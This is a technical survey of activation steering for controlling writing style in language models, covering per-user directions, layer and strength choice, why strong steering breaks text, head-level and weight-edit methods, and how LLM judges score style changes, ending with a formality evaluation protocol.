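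FleetPilot did fairly well with little data. With about six past texts per person, it scored 0.254 on abstracts, compared with 0.250 for StyleVector and 0.256 for SynthesizeMe, a method based on personalized scoring of candidate answers. With about 59 texts, FleetPilot reached 0.259. On headlines from three later periods, it beat StyleVector by 0.013 to 0.026, but it beat the adapters by at most 0.010.

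The directions take up less than 1 MB per person, compared with 18 MB for an adapter. Finding and adding them made generation about 15% slower for headlines and 6% slower for abstracts. The system also has to keep the person's texts, while StyleVector can discard them after computing the vector.

StyleVector, SteerX and FleetPilot were all scored against texts people had already written, and the writers never saw the results. Those scores can't show whether people got the style they wanted, because someone who writes rambling emails may well want an assistant that writes short ones.

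### Several directions for one writer

Zhang and colleagues concede that one vector may mix a person's vocabulary, sentence structure and way of organizing a text. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, 2026) compute a separate direction for each of several aspects of style, including tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. For each aspect, they have a model paraphrase a text by the writer with that aspect reversed, for example by making figurative language literal. The content should stay the same, so the writer's favourite subject cancels out of the direction more reliably than when a model writes a new text from the same prompt.

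The directions for one writer had a common part and parts that conflicted. A plain average partly cancels the conflicting parts, so Tran and colleagues combine the directions using weights that depend on their size and agreement. On Reddit and Twitter texts, this beat two single-direction methods, including a version of StyleVector, on all three of the team's measures of style similarity.

Telling the model to imitate the example also produced high style scores, but the model achieved them by copying the example's wording. Human annotators preferred the steered Reddit texts to those of TinyStyler, a model trained specifically to imitate authors. These annotators were judging other people's styles, so their preference is evidence of better imitation but only weak evidence of what the writers themselves would have liked.

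### One direction shared by 21 tutors

Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, go the other way and learn one direction for everybody, with a separate strength for each person. Their data are online mathematics lessons by 21 human tutors. They first fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on all the tutors' replies, so that it writes like an average tutor. Then they train the direction on preference pairs, with the real tutor's reply as the preferred response and the fine-tuned model's reply as the rejected one. The loss resembles that of BiPO, without the random change of sign. During generation, the program computes:

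new activation = old activation + overall strength × tutor's coefficient × shared direction

The coefficients are positive and average 1. Lee and colleagues describe tutors with low coefficients as warm and inclined to explain each step, and those with high coefficients as focused on finishing the task.

In one lesson, a student wrongly answered "1" when asked what to divide 3 by to get 1. The real tutor wrote, "Almost, try again?" The fine-tuned model explained the step instead, while the steered model began "Nearly, not 1" and asked the question again. The steered model did worse in another case, answering "Yes" with a thumbs-up to a student who had left out part of a sum.

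In the middle part of the lessons, a judge found the steered reply closer to the real tutor's style than the unsteered one in 58.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This is a modest improvement, and it may not be specific to each tutor. The reported spread of the learned coefficients implies that most lie between about 0.9 and 1.1, so the model is steered by nearly the same amount for a warm tutor as for a brisk one. Much of the gain could come from making the model sound more like real tutors in general. Swapping the coefficients between tutors would test this. Lee and colleagues didn't ask tutors or students what they thought, or compare steering with a prompt that describes the tutor.

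### Letting people set the strength themselves

A system can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their old texts. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, built three chatbots that set the steering strength in different ways. The first has a slider that users can move at any time. The second has users choose between answers produced at different strengths before the conversation, until their choice settles. The third adjusts the strength in the background, according to how positively users respond.

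The vectors come from linear classifiers trained on contrasting answers by GPT-4o. They control preferences about what the chatbot recommends and have little to do with writing style. For example, moving the cost slider from one end to the other changes the chatbot's suggestions from Michelin-starred restaurants to casual chains.

Fourteen people tried the chatbots, along with an ordinary one that they could control only through prompts. Bo and colleagues conclude that steering could match people's underlying preferences better than prompting alone when the system has no information about the user yet. With so few participants, this is an early indication at best. The finding also concerns a choice that people can easily recognize in the answer, and they may find it harder to say where they want a slider for warmth or formality. The participants differed in how much control they wanted and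 whether they wanted a setting to persist, so no single design is likely to suit everyone.

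## Choosing where and how strongly to apply a direction

A developer building a slider for warmth or formality has to choose which layers and tokens to add the direction to, and how strongly. Poor choices can make a good direction fail. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, vectors for authors' styles reached 36.0% style accuracy when applied at layers 18 to 20 of a 36-layer model, but only 2.5% when applied at all 36 layers. That is far below the accuracy that a text's content alone would give, so the output had presumably broken down.

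### One layer or all of them

Most researchers steer near the middle of the model. The usual explanation is that later layers rework a direction added early before it affects the wording, while a direction added late leaves too few layers to turn the change into fluent text. *DimSteer* (2026) tested six layers of Qwen3.5-4B on four writing prompts and found that the best layer varied with the prompt and style, though layers 18 to 24 most reliably changed the text visibly while keeping it fluent.

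Testing every layer means generating and judging a lot of text. To reduce this work, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by d′, the gap between the averages of the two groups of examples divided by their typical spread. With directions averaged over tokens, the top-ranked layer gave a median of 89% of the improvement possible at the best layer. Trying the top three gave 100%, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. For directions computed from prompts alone, the top-ranked layer gave 80%. Detecting an attribute doesn't guarantee control over it, but when a direction does work, detection seems to be a decent guide to the best layer for it. These tests targeted behaviours such as sycophancy. For style, Tran and colleagues found tone and perspective easiest to detect in layers 10 to 20.

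Steering every layer can work if each push is small enough. Diallo and colleagues steer this way, and had people rate texts produced at different strengths. In the author-style experiment, adding one vector moved the activation by about a third of the activation's length, and 36 such pushes in a row would overwhelm the model's own computation. A trained network that predicted a separate edit for each layer failed less badly when applied to every layer, probably because it could learn to make smaller edits at the more sensitive layers.

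### Comparing strengths between papers

Papers report strengths such as 0.3, 2 or 10, but these numbers mean little on their own. The size of a push also depends on the length of the vector, and its effect depends on the length of the activation:

relative push = strength × length of vector / length of activation

Suppose two teams steer a model whose activations have a length of 100. One team adds a vector of length 20 at one layer with a strength of 1, which shifts the activations by 20. The other scales its vectors to length 1 and adds them at three layers with a strength of 10. The residual stream carries earlier additions forward, so the three shifts add up to 30 if the vectors point the same way, or about 17 if they are perpendicular. These totals ignore how the layers in between respond. The second team's intervention could therefore be stronger or weaker than the first's, even though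 its strength setting is ten times as high.

The layer and strength vary between models even within one study. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steers towards impoliteness with a strength of 0.5 at layer 16 of OLMo-3-7B and 0.15 at layer 20 of Apertus-8B.

Xenos and colleagues make strengths easier to compare by scaling the direction to length 1 and multiplying it by the length of the current activation:

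new activation = old activation + strength × length of old activation × direction

When pushes are scaled by activation length, a strength of 0.2 always means a push one-fifth as long as the activation, but the same strength can still have different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales its pushes this way. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the activation length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same settings produced a push about 2.5 times as long at layer 24, and the text lost coherence. The paper attributes this to the larger push. But the push was the same size relative to the activation, so the layer's closeness to the output may also matter.

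### Every token or only the first few

Most programs add the direction at every token they generate. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, add it only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four, and generate the rest of the output without it. They tested this on four open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered refusal of harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a math problem.

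Steering only a few tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less loss of accuracy on test questions. It even changed the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but lowered accuracy somewhat. For politeness and sentiment, an ordinary prompt also worked well.

A brief push can last because later tokens read earlier ones through attention, which takes a weighted average of information from them. If the weights stay the same, one token can stand in for several with a stronger push:

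strength at one token = strength at each token × total attention weight on the steered tokens / attention weight on the one token

If a later token attends equally to five earlier tokens, a push of 0.5 at only one of them changes what it receives through attention as much as a push of 0.1 at all five. An early push also changes the first words of the answer, which influence the rest. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate these two effects.

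Their results fit Ye and colleagues' finding that the activation just before an answer is the most useful for computing a direction. Bao and colleagues also preserved far more of the model's mathematical ability by steering only four prompt tokens than by steering throughout. It is still unknown whether a tone set at the first token lasts through several pages of text.

### Why too much strength breaks the text

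In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B to be humorous, asked it how to recycle household items, and added a humour direction at increasing strengths. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100.

| Strength | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

The prompt had already made the model funny, so steering added almost nothing before it seriously damaged the answer. At a strength of 1, the answer drifted into jokes about Bruce Willis, and at 2 it was mostly the word "like". Other styles can be steered more strongly. An appeal to save a bookshop, steered towards passion, still scored about 85 for coherence at a strength of 1.5.

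Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain the collapse mathematically in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it normalizes the final activation, which roughly means scaling it to a standard length without changing its direction. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (3, 4) and (−2, 1). Scaled to length 1, these are (0.60, 0.80) and (−0.89, 0.45), so the model predicts different next words. Adding (1, 0) with a strength of 100 changes the activations to (103, 4) and (98, 1). After scaling, these are about (1.00, 0.04) and (1.00, 0.01), so the model makes nearly the same prediction whatever the user asked.

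Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens in standard transformers as the steering strength grows. Later layers can't undo it because they also normalize their inputs, which limits how much they can add.

They also studied intermediate strengths in a simplified model. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls, while that of a few keeps rising. The probability peaks earlier for tokens unrelated to the target than for related ones, which leaves a useful range of strengths before the output collapses onto a few words. Real language models showed a similar pattern. When the models were steered towards joy at a strength of 200, their most probable next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", so a direction for a joyful manner, applied strongly enough, produces words about joy.

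For small strengths, the increase in the model's average prediction error is proportional to the square of the strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed the U-shaped curve on a million tokens of web text and concluded that steering always hurts overall performance. That conclusion is a little too strong. Most web pages aren't joyful, so a model that successfully writes in a joyful style should predict them less well, and part of the increase in error is the intended effect.

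They advise finding the strength at which the output starts to degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest expression of the target that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. That search needs a measure that detects broken text. Izawa and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of six traits, even when the written answers had degenerated.

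### In-distribution steering

The best strength also depends on the text so far. When steering toward formality, an answer that is already formal needs weaker steering than a casual one, so a fixed strength doesn't suit both. Vogels and colleagues set the strength separately for each token and layer, as high as possible while keeping the activation within its usual range.

One way to choose the strength is to keep steered activations, where possible, within the range seen when the model already shows the target behaviour. To find that range, the method collects activations from prompts that produce the behaviour, reduces them to the few directions along which they vary most, and measures each activation's distance from the average. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a given gap as larger in directions where activations normally vary little. The limit is the distance within which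 95% of the examples fall. For each new activation, the method solves a quadratic equation for the largest strength that stays within the limit. If no strength does, it uses the one that comes closest. It steers only at layers where the direction clearly separates examples of the target behaviour from the contrasting examples.

Suppose there is a single dimension, its usual range ends at 7, and the vector adds 2 per unit of strength. An activation at 1 gets a strength of 3, because 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, and an activation at 6 gets a strength of 0.5.

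Vogels and colleagues tested six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on three open-ended tasks, which concerned invented facts, a preference for immediate rewards, and refusal. The table averages their results over tasks and models. "Corrected" is the share of undesired answers that steering fixed, and is negative when steering made things worse. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, and very high values suggest broken text.

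| Method | Corrected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA, another adaptive method | 0.18 | 7.7 |

The adaptive limit clearly helped, but some of its advantage over fixed strengths may come from steering harder or at more layers. In Gemma-2-2B, its average strength over all layers and tokens was 0.21 for invented facts and 0.33 for immediate rewards, compared with 0.08 for the fixed strength of 1. On refusal, where the averages were closer (0.12 adaptive, 0.08 fixed), the fixed strength of 1 did almost as well across the six models. A fixed strength tuned for each task would have been a better test.

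MERA's results show that varying the strength by token isn't enough by itself to keep the output coherent. MERA sets the strength from a linear classifier's score, with no limit based on the usual range, and on one refusal prompt it made Gemma-2-2B repeat the word "here". In-distribution steering produces text with low perplexity, but this is only moderately reassuring because Izawa and colleagues found that perplexity often failed to track coherence. Nobody has yet shown that in-distribution steering helps with tone or formality, though its calculation isn't specific to behaviours.

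### Style modulation heads

Izawa and colleagues suspect that the residual stream is a poor place to intervene because it mixes the output of every earlier layer. A difference of means taken there includes unrelated features, and strong steering amplifies those too. The researchers looked for the components that produce the style and steered only those.

Their candidates were attention heads. Each attention step consists of several heads that read the earlier tokens separately, and the step's contribution to the residual stream is the sum of the heads' contributions. The search has two stages:

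1. They compute a difference of means at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward step, then compare the directions across layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction in the residual stream changes gradually until the attention step of layer 20, shifts sharply there, and then stays nearly constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift comes at layer 14.
2. Within that layer, they score each head by the dot product of its own contribution to the difference and the whole attention step's difference. A head scores highly if it contributes a lot in the same direction as the total.

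Suppose the attention step's total difference is (4, 0), made up of (3, 1) from one head, (2, −1) from a second and (−1, 0) from a third. The scores are 12, 8 and −4, so the first two heads produce the trait and the third counteracts it.

Three heads stood out in each model. They were the same for all six traits in Llama and for five of the six in Qwen, where inventing facts depended on heads one layer earlier. The traits included humour and passion as well as malice and flattery. As a check, the researchers prompted Qwen to show a trait and set the output of the high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in two other layers. The trait scores fell sharply while coherence stayed stable, and removing random heads had no such effect.

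They then compared places to steer by the average trait score they could reach at each while keeping coherence at 80 or above. The table gives the more conservative of their two versions of this measure, for adding a trait to a model with a neutral prompt.

| Where the direction is added | Humour, Qwen | Humour, Llama | Passion, Qwen | Passion, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, after the whole layer | 10.7 | 5.5 | 90.0 | 83.4 |
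| Residual stream, after attention | 12.4 | 20.1 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Output of the attention step | 13.3 | 8.7 | 91.6 | 78.1 |
| Three heads | 40.8 | 47.1 | 92.8 | 93.1 |

Choosing which attention heads to steer made a large difference for humour but helped little for passion, because passion was easy to add almost anywhere. On the researchers' main version of the measure, which also covers removing traits, steering the chosen heads ranked first in 20 of 24 comparisons. They tried many strengths at each location, so differences in strength can't explain the result.

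In the larger models Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, Izawa and colleagues again found influential heads, but in several layers, and comparing directions across layers no longer clearly identified a single layer. A developer using such a model would have to test more locations by generating text.

### Xu and Sheng's permanent edit

The methods so far intervene while the model writes. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, change the weights once, so that generation needs no extra step. They run 10,000 harmless instructions through a model with and without a system prompt for the style, average the difference at the last token, and scale it to length 1 to get a direction *r*. They then edit the matrices that write the attention and feed-forward contributions into the residual stream:

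W′ = W ± α r rᵀ W

Where the original matrix *W* would contribute the vector *y*, the edited matrix contributes *y* ± α(*r* · *y*)*r*, where *r* · *y* is the component of *y* along the style direction. Amplifying multiplies this component by 1 + α, and suppressing multiplies it by 1 − α. The part of *y* perpendicular to *r* stays the same.

This differs from adding a vector, as the table shows for three values of the component.

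| Original component | Edit, amplifying at α = 1.2 | Edit, suppressing at α = 1 | Adding 1.2 × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| −3 | −6.6 | 0 | −1.8 |

The edit only rescales the component that each contribution already has along the style direction. It leaves a contribution with no such component unchanged, and it strengthens any component that points away from the style. The edit can therefore amplify a style only if the model's ordinary contributions already tend to point towards it, at least in some layers. Its α can't be compared with the strength of an added vector, even after adjusting for length. Other permanent edits do add a vector, as Cho and colleagues do by writing theirs into a layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output for every input.

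Xu and Sheng tested values of α from 0.5 to 1.9, and the best were between 1.1 and 1.4. The table gives their averages for Llama-3-8B over eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. GPT-4 rated quality from 1 to 10 and judged whether each answer showed the style.

| Method | Share of answers in the style | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 7.89 |
| Edit, best α for each style | 0.95 | 7.13 |
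| Edit, α = 1.0 | 0.45 | 5.23 |
| Edit followed by DPO | 0.96 | 7.95 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 7.62 |
| DPO fine-tuning | 0.82 | 7.71 |

In the paper's own averages, system prompts score higher than the edit on both quality and adherence to the style, although the text says the edit matches them on quality and achieves substantially higher adherence. The edit scores higher than DPO on adherence but lower on quality. The claim of higher adherence than system prompts holds only for mixed styles, where the edit scored 0.95 for pessimistic and poetic writing and 0.92 for poetic writing with emoji, compared with 0.75 for a system prompt. Quality was still slightly higher with the prompt.

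The drop in quality to 5.23 at α = 1.0 is puzzling, because a weaker edit should express the style less but also do less damage. GPT-4 was told to consider style as well when rating quality, which could explain part of the drop, but the original model scored 7.89 with none of the style.

A permanent edit has a practical advantage in long conversations. Xu and Sheng simulated a chat program that discards the oldest text once the conversation exceeds 8,192 tokens. After about 36 turns, the program discarded the system prompt and the prompted model lost the style, while the edited model kept it in over 98% of its answers. But a program that always keeps the system prompt would avoid this failure without changing the weights.

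The edit lowered Llama's MMLU score by only half a point, to 68.75, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 59.05 to 55.64. The edit also couldn't produce a detailed persona. When Xu and Sheng tried to create a botanist who specializes in subtropical orchids, the answers were inconsistent and lacked the expertise that a prompt produced.

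## How an automated judge scores a change of style

Suppose a developer steers a chatbot towards formality. The steering succeeds if the chatbot's answers are more formal than its unsteered answers, keep the same content, remain coherent, and don't change in other ways, such as becoming colder. One overall score can't show whether all four conditions are met, because a large gain in formality could hide a loss of content.

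Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023), in *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, used separate prompts to have models score style change, content preservation and naturalness. The models rated the difference in style from 1 to 5, the preservation of content from 0 (a completely different topic) to 1 (an identical topic), and the naturalness of the new sentence from 1 to 5. In one example, "Overall, it was horrible" is rewritten as "Overall, it was great". The rewrite gets full marks on all three, although it reverses the reviewer's opinion, which anyone choosing a restaurant would count as content. It gets full marks for content because that prompt asks only about topic. The style prompt also has a gap, because it asks how different the two styles are without naming the intended one.

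Content is harder to check in steering than in rewriting, because there is no original text to compare against. The model writes the steered and neutral answers separately, and even two neutral answers to the same question may use different examples. AxBench scores whether an answer addresses the instruction, which catches answers that ignore the question but may miss a wrong date. Subbiah and colleagues score only expression and coherence.

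### Rating one text at a time

In recent steering work, the judge most often rates an answer from 0 to 100 against a description of the attribute, such as "a formal and professional tone". It scores coherence in response to a separate prompt. The fine scale is useful for comparing steering strengths, but a high score doesn't show that steering caused it. In the humour experiment by Izawa and colleagues, the prompt used to generate the answers accounted for nearly all of the high score, and steering added only a small gain over the unsteered answers.

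A judge may also give high scores to almost anything. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for personalized style, tests for this by asking each candidate judge to score how well a text follows a principle and, separately, how well the same text avoids that principle. On its scale, the two scores should add up to about 11. A judge that gives a text 8 for being formal and 3 for avoiding formality passes, while one that gives it 8 and 7 is probably rewarding something else, such as general quality. Across many texts, one score should also fall as the other rises.

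When a user has several preferences, a judge can rate each from −2 to 2. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, introduced this format with PLUME, a set of email and summary tasks for simulated users. The judge sees the text and one preference, discusses relevant excerpts, and picks an option from "clearly contradicts" (−2) to "clearly exhibits" (2). The score is the average over the preferences:

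score = sum of the ratings / number of preferences

If an email gets 2 for formal tone, 1 for alliteration, −1 for second-person narrative and 0 for intense emotion, its score is (2 + 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Ratings of 2, 2, −2 and 0 give the same average, although that email clearly contradicts one of the requests, so the individual ratings are worth reporting too.

The baseline on this scale is also below zero. In PLUME, models given no information about the user's preferences scored about −1, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues deliberately chose preferences that models don't follow by default. Models given the true preferences scored between 1.7 and 2. A score of 0.5 is therefore roughly halfway between the scores of models given no preferences and those given the true ones.

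A judge can instead give a simpler yes/no label. In *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), GPT-4o-mini judges whether steering succeeded, rates the strength of the shift on a scale from 0 to 5, and checks whether the steered text is coherent. An incoherent text counts as a failure with a strength of zero. The share of successes is easy to understand, but the label alone doesn't distinguish a faint trace of the style from a strong one. The judge also has no neutral answer to compare against, so it can count a style the model would have used anyway as a steering success.

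Some researchers use a trained classifier instead of a prompted judge. It returns a probability that the text has a given style, for example 0.95 for joy. Diallo and colleagues used classifiers alongside human ratings of steered emotion. A fixed classifier gives the same text the same score every time and takes little compute to run. However, the probability measures how certain the classifier is, not how strong the style is, so a mildly cheerful text can score as high as a very cheerful one. A classifier that relies on emotional words could also give "sadly sadly sadly" a high score for sadness. Training a classifier requires labelled examples of the style, and it may work badly on texts unlike them.

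### Comparing with the neutral response

In their pairwise prompt, Cho and colleagues tell the judge it is an expert evaluator of conversation quality, show it the styled and neutral responses labelled A and B, and ask which shows more of the attribute being tested, such as friendliness. The judge must answer "A" or "B", without ties. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the styled response.

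Suppose the styled response wins 68 of 100 pairs. If the style had no effect, each pair would be like a coin flip, and the probability of exactly *k* wins would be:

probability of *k* wins = (number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 100) / 2^100

Adding this up from 68 to 100 wins gives about 0.0002. We double it because 32 wins or fewer would have been just as surprising, so the p-value is about 0.0004. Luck is a poor explanation for 68 wins, though it could easily explain 58, which has a p-value of 0.13. The usual 5% standard requires at least 61 wins. We are less certain about the size of the effect, since 68 wins are compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 76%.

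This binomial test assumes that the pairs are independent. If 100 pairs come from 20 questions with five answers each, the styled response may win every time on some questions. In the extreme case where all five verdicts on each question agree, 70 wins out of 100 amount to 14 out of 20, and the p-value is 0.12. In one analysis, Cho and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the verdicts for each user message before testing whether the averages differ from 50%.

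A win rate measures how often one response beats the other, not by how much. If steering adds one formal word to every answer, the steered answers could win every comparison. Cho and colleagues also don't give their judge the user's message, so it can't assess whether a response answers that message.

The judge may also pick whichever text looks odd. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, guard against this by randomly choosing which end of the scale to ask about. When they steer a text towards happiness, they ask the judge to pick either the happier text or the sadder one. A judge that always picked the odd-looking text would be right only half the time. They allow ties but count them as failures, which lowers the score expected from guessing. If the judge declares a tie in 20% of pairs and guesses in the rest,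 its expected score is 40%, so the coin-flip test above would need a lower baseline.

### Coherence thresholds

Stronger steering can raise the expression score while making the text incoherent. Suppose strengths of 1, 2 and 3 give expression scores of 55, 72 and 85, and coherence scores of 92, 81 and 48. If we require a coherence score of at least 75, we would choose a strength of 2. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of most personas peaked at low or moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. A minority of traits, mostly related to format and style, benefited from stronger steering. For these traits, choosing the strength by expression alone would be especially likely to produce incoherent text.

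The choice of threshold can also change which method ranks first. Subbiah and colleagues steered Llama3.1-8B towards two attributes at once and compared five ways of combining the directions.

| How the two directions were combined | Expression | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Added after removing their overlap | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Added at different layers | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Averaged at their tuned strengths | 52.3 | 65.0 |
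| Averaged at equal length, layer 20 | 49.2 | 87.6 |
| Averaged at equal length, layer 16 | 46.2 | 94.5 |

With a threshold of 50, which earlier studies generally used, the first method wins. At 60, averaging at tuned strengths wins. At 75, the level Subbiah and colleagues prefer, averaging at equal length at layer 20 wins, and at 90 the same method at layer 16 wins. The differences in coherence are large, but the expression scores have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so their order is much less certain.

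Methods are easier to compare at the same coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte search for the steering strengths that bring a method just above and just below a coherence of 80, then interpolate the trait score. For example, if one strength gives a coherence of 84 and a trait score of 60, and another gives a coherence of 76 and a trait score of 70, the interpolated score at 80 is 65. The ranking still depends on the coherence level chosen. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference of means narrowly beat the trained single-layer vector at a coherence of 80, but when both had to match the average coherence of prompted answers, the trained vector scored 52 and the difference of means scored 35.

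A fixed coherence threshold can be unfair to a model or prompt that already scores low without steering. In Izawa and colleagues' experiment, the humorously prompted answers scored 78.3 for coherence before steering, so they would already fail a threshold of 80. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead requires at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with a suitable system prompt. That rule would set the threshold for the humorous answers at about 70.5.

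Coherence scores from different papers may not measure the same thing. Izawa and colleagues count the absence of invented facts as part of coherence, while *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* covers fluency, structure and grammar. A coherence prompt can also penalize the style that steering is meant to produce. Heyman and Vandeputte had to change their prompt because it required proper English, and some of their tests steered the model to answer in other languages. A stream-of-consciousness style could lose points in the same way.

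A setting can also pass on its average score even when some of its answers are broken. If 75 answers score 100 and 25 are gibberish that scores zero, the average is 75 and the setting just passes. So it's better to limit the share of broken answers as well.

### Order, length, samples and a second judge

A judge may favour whichever text comes first. Suppose it picks the first of two equally formal texts 60% of the time. If the steered text always comes first, steering that has no effect will appear to win 60% of the time. Putting the texts in random order makes the expected win rate 50%, although the bias still adds noise. Judging each pair in both orders also shows how often the verdict changes with the order.

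Length must also be controlled, because a longer answer may seem more informative or more expert. For each message, Cho and colleagues generate five neutral responses without a length limit and average their word counts. If the responses have 80, 95, 100, 110 and 115 words, the target is 100. They then ask for about 100 words in both the neutral and the styled prompts, and check afterwards that the two groups of responses have similar lengths. This check matters even more for steering, because a steered model may not follow the length request. They leave out "concise", "detailed" and "short", because matching length would remove much of what these words mean.

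The judge and its prompt should stay the same throughout an experiment, because a change in either could look like an effect of steering. Even small changes in the prompt's wording can matter. Ostheimer and colleagues found that one model mostly gave unusable answers when a prompt called the sentences "A" and "B" instead of "S1" and "S2". They wrote 11 prompts for each quality, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them, which made the results more robust.

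Repeating comparisons with a second judge tests how far a result depends on the first. Cho and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their judge, then had GPT-5.5 repeat most of the comparisons. The two judges gave the same verdict on 76% of individual pairs, but the win rates they produced for each combination of requested and judged style differed by 3.4 percentage points on average. This supports using judges for averages over many pairs more than for single texts. It doesn't show that either judge's verdicts match people's, because two models can share a bias.

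Several samples per prompt are necessary because the model's output is partly random. Cho and colleagues draw five responses per message, and Heyman and Vandeputte draw ten per question. More samples give a better estimate for each question, but they don't remove the need for a wider range of questions.

Researchers also need separate questions for choosing the settings and for the final test. Subbiah and colleagues try two layers and five strengths, then up to 11 finer strengths around the best one, with five random questions per setting. The best score in such a search is partly due to chance. If 20 settings were equally good and each average had a standard error of 5 points, the top-scoring setting would look about 9 points better than it is. Subbiah and colleagues report their first results on the same tasks they used for tuning, so they call those results a best case.

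A comparison is also unfair if only one method is tested on data that wasn't used to tune it. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* reports the accuracy of the averaged vectors on the validation set used to choose their settings, but reports the accuracy of the learned vectors on a test set. This favours the averaged vectors.

### When one judge does everything

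Using fresh questions doesn't correct a bias in the judge. Suppose a judge gives higher formality scores to answers that contain the word "furthermore". A model told to be formal writes 100 answers, and half of them contain the word. If the judge keeps 90% of those and 60% of the others, 45 answers with "furthermore" and 30 without it remain. The word's share has risen from 50% to 60%, so the style direction computed from these answers represents the word more strongly. The same judge's scores then favor the layer and strength that produce "furthermore" most often, and the steered answers score high for formality. The scores would look consistent at every stage, but a human reader might notice only that the answers keep repeating "furthermore".

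Like Subbiah and colleagues, other researchers give one judge several jobs. In their persona experiments, Heyman and Vandeputte use the same judges to filter the training answers and to grade the results. They also use the judge's trait score for each answer to set the steering strength during training, so a bias in those scores can affect the learned vector even after filtering. In PLUME, GPT-4o plays the users and grades the assistant's writing, and in one set of experiments it is also the assistant.

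Changing the scoring format doesn't remove a judge's bias. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* checks its 0 to 100 scores with a tournament in which the same judge compares pairs of answers. This can show whether the ranking depends on the numerical scale, but a judge that gives higher scores to answers containing "furthermore" would probably also pick them in a tournament. Using a judge from another model family for the final grade is a stronger check. For attributes that a program can detect, such as bullet points or capital letters, a script avoids the judge's bias. The answers still need a coherence check, because incoherent text can also have these attributes.

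### A protocol for formality

The following procedure combines these controls to test one formality direction in an open model. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. **Choose the questions and judges.** Write 250 everyday questions. Use 100 to compute the direction, 50 to choose the settings and 100 for the final test. Choose judges A and B from different model families, neither of them the family of the steered model. On a few dozen ordinary answers, check that each judge's scores for "formal" and "informal" move in opposite directions.
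2. **Compute the direction.** Have the model answer the first 100 questions twice, once formally and once informally, with the same facts and similar length. Judge A rates formality from 0 to 100. Keep a pair only if the formal answer scores above 50 and the informal one below 50, and drop both answers otherwise. Compute the difference of means from the remaining pairs.
3. **Choose the layer and strength.** Try several combinations on the next 50 questions, with three answers per question. Judge A rates formality and coherence. Discard any setting whose average coherence is below 90% of the neutral answers' average, or where more than 2% of answers score below 50. Of the remaining settings, pick the one with the highest formality score, and change nothing after this.
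4. **Generate the test answers.** For each of the last 100 questions, generate five neutral answers without a length limit and compute their average word count. Then generate five neutral and five steered answers, asking for that length each time. Check the lengths afterwards. If they still differ clearly, repeat the analysis on pairs with similar lengths.
5. **Compare formality.** Pair the neutral and steered answers at random, which gives five pairs per question. Judge B sees each pair in random order. Ask for the more formal answer in half the pairs and the less formal one in the rest, without allowing ties. The steered model wins a question if at least three of the five verdicts favour it as more formal. This gives 100 separate results for the binomial test, and at least 61 wins are needed to meet the 5% standard.
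6. **Check content and coherence.** Show judge B each question with a neutral and a steered answer, and ask whether the steered one answers it and whether the two contradict each other on any fact. Do the same with pairs of neutral answers, to see how often they disagree without steering. Have judge B rate coherence too, and apply the limits from step 3 to the new scores.
7. **Check other attributes.** Repeat step 5 for friendliness, efficiency and confidence. Testing three attributes gives chance three opportunities to produce a false alarm, so use the Holm correction. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the last below 0.05, stopping at the first failure. With 100 questions, a result near 50% could still hide a shift of several percentage points.
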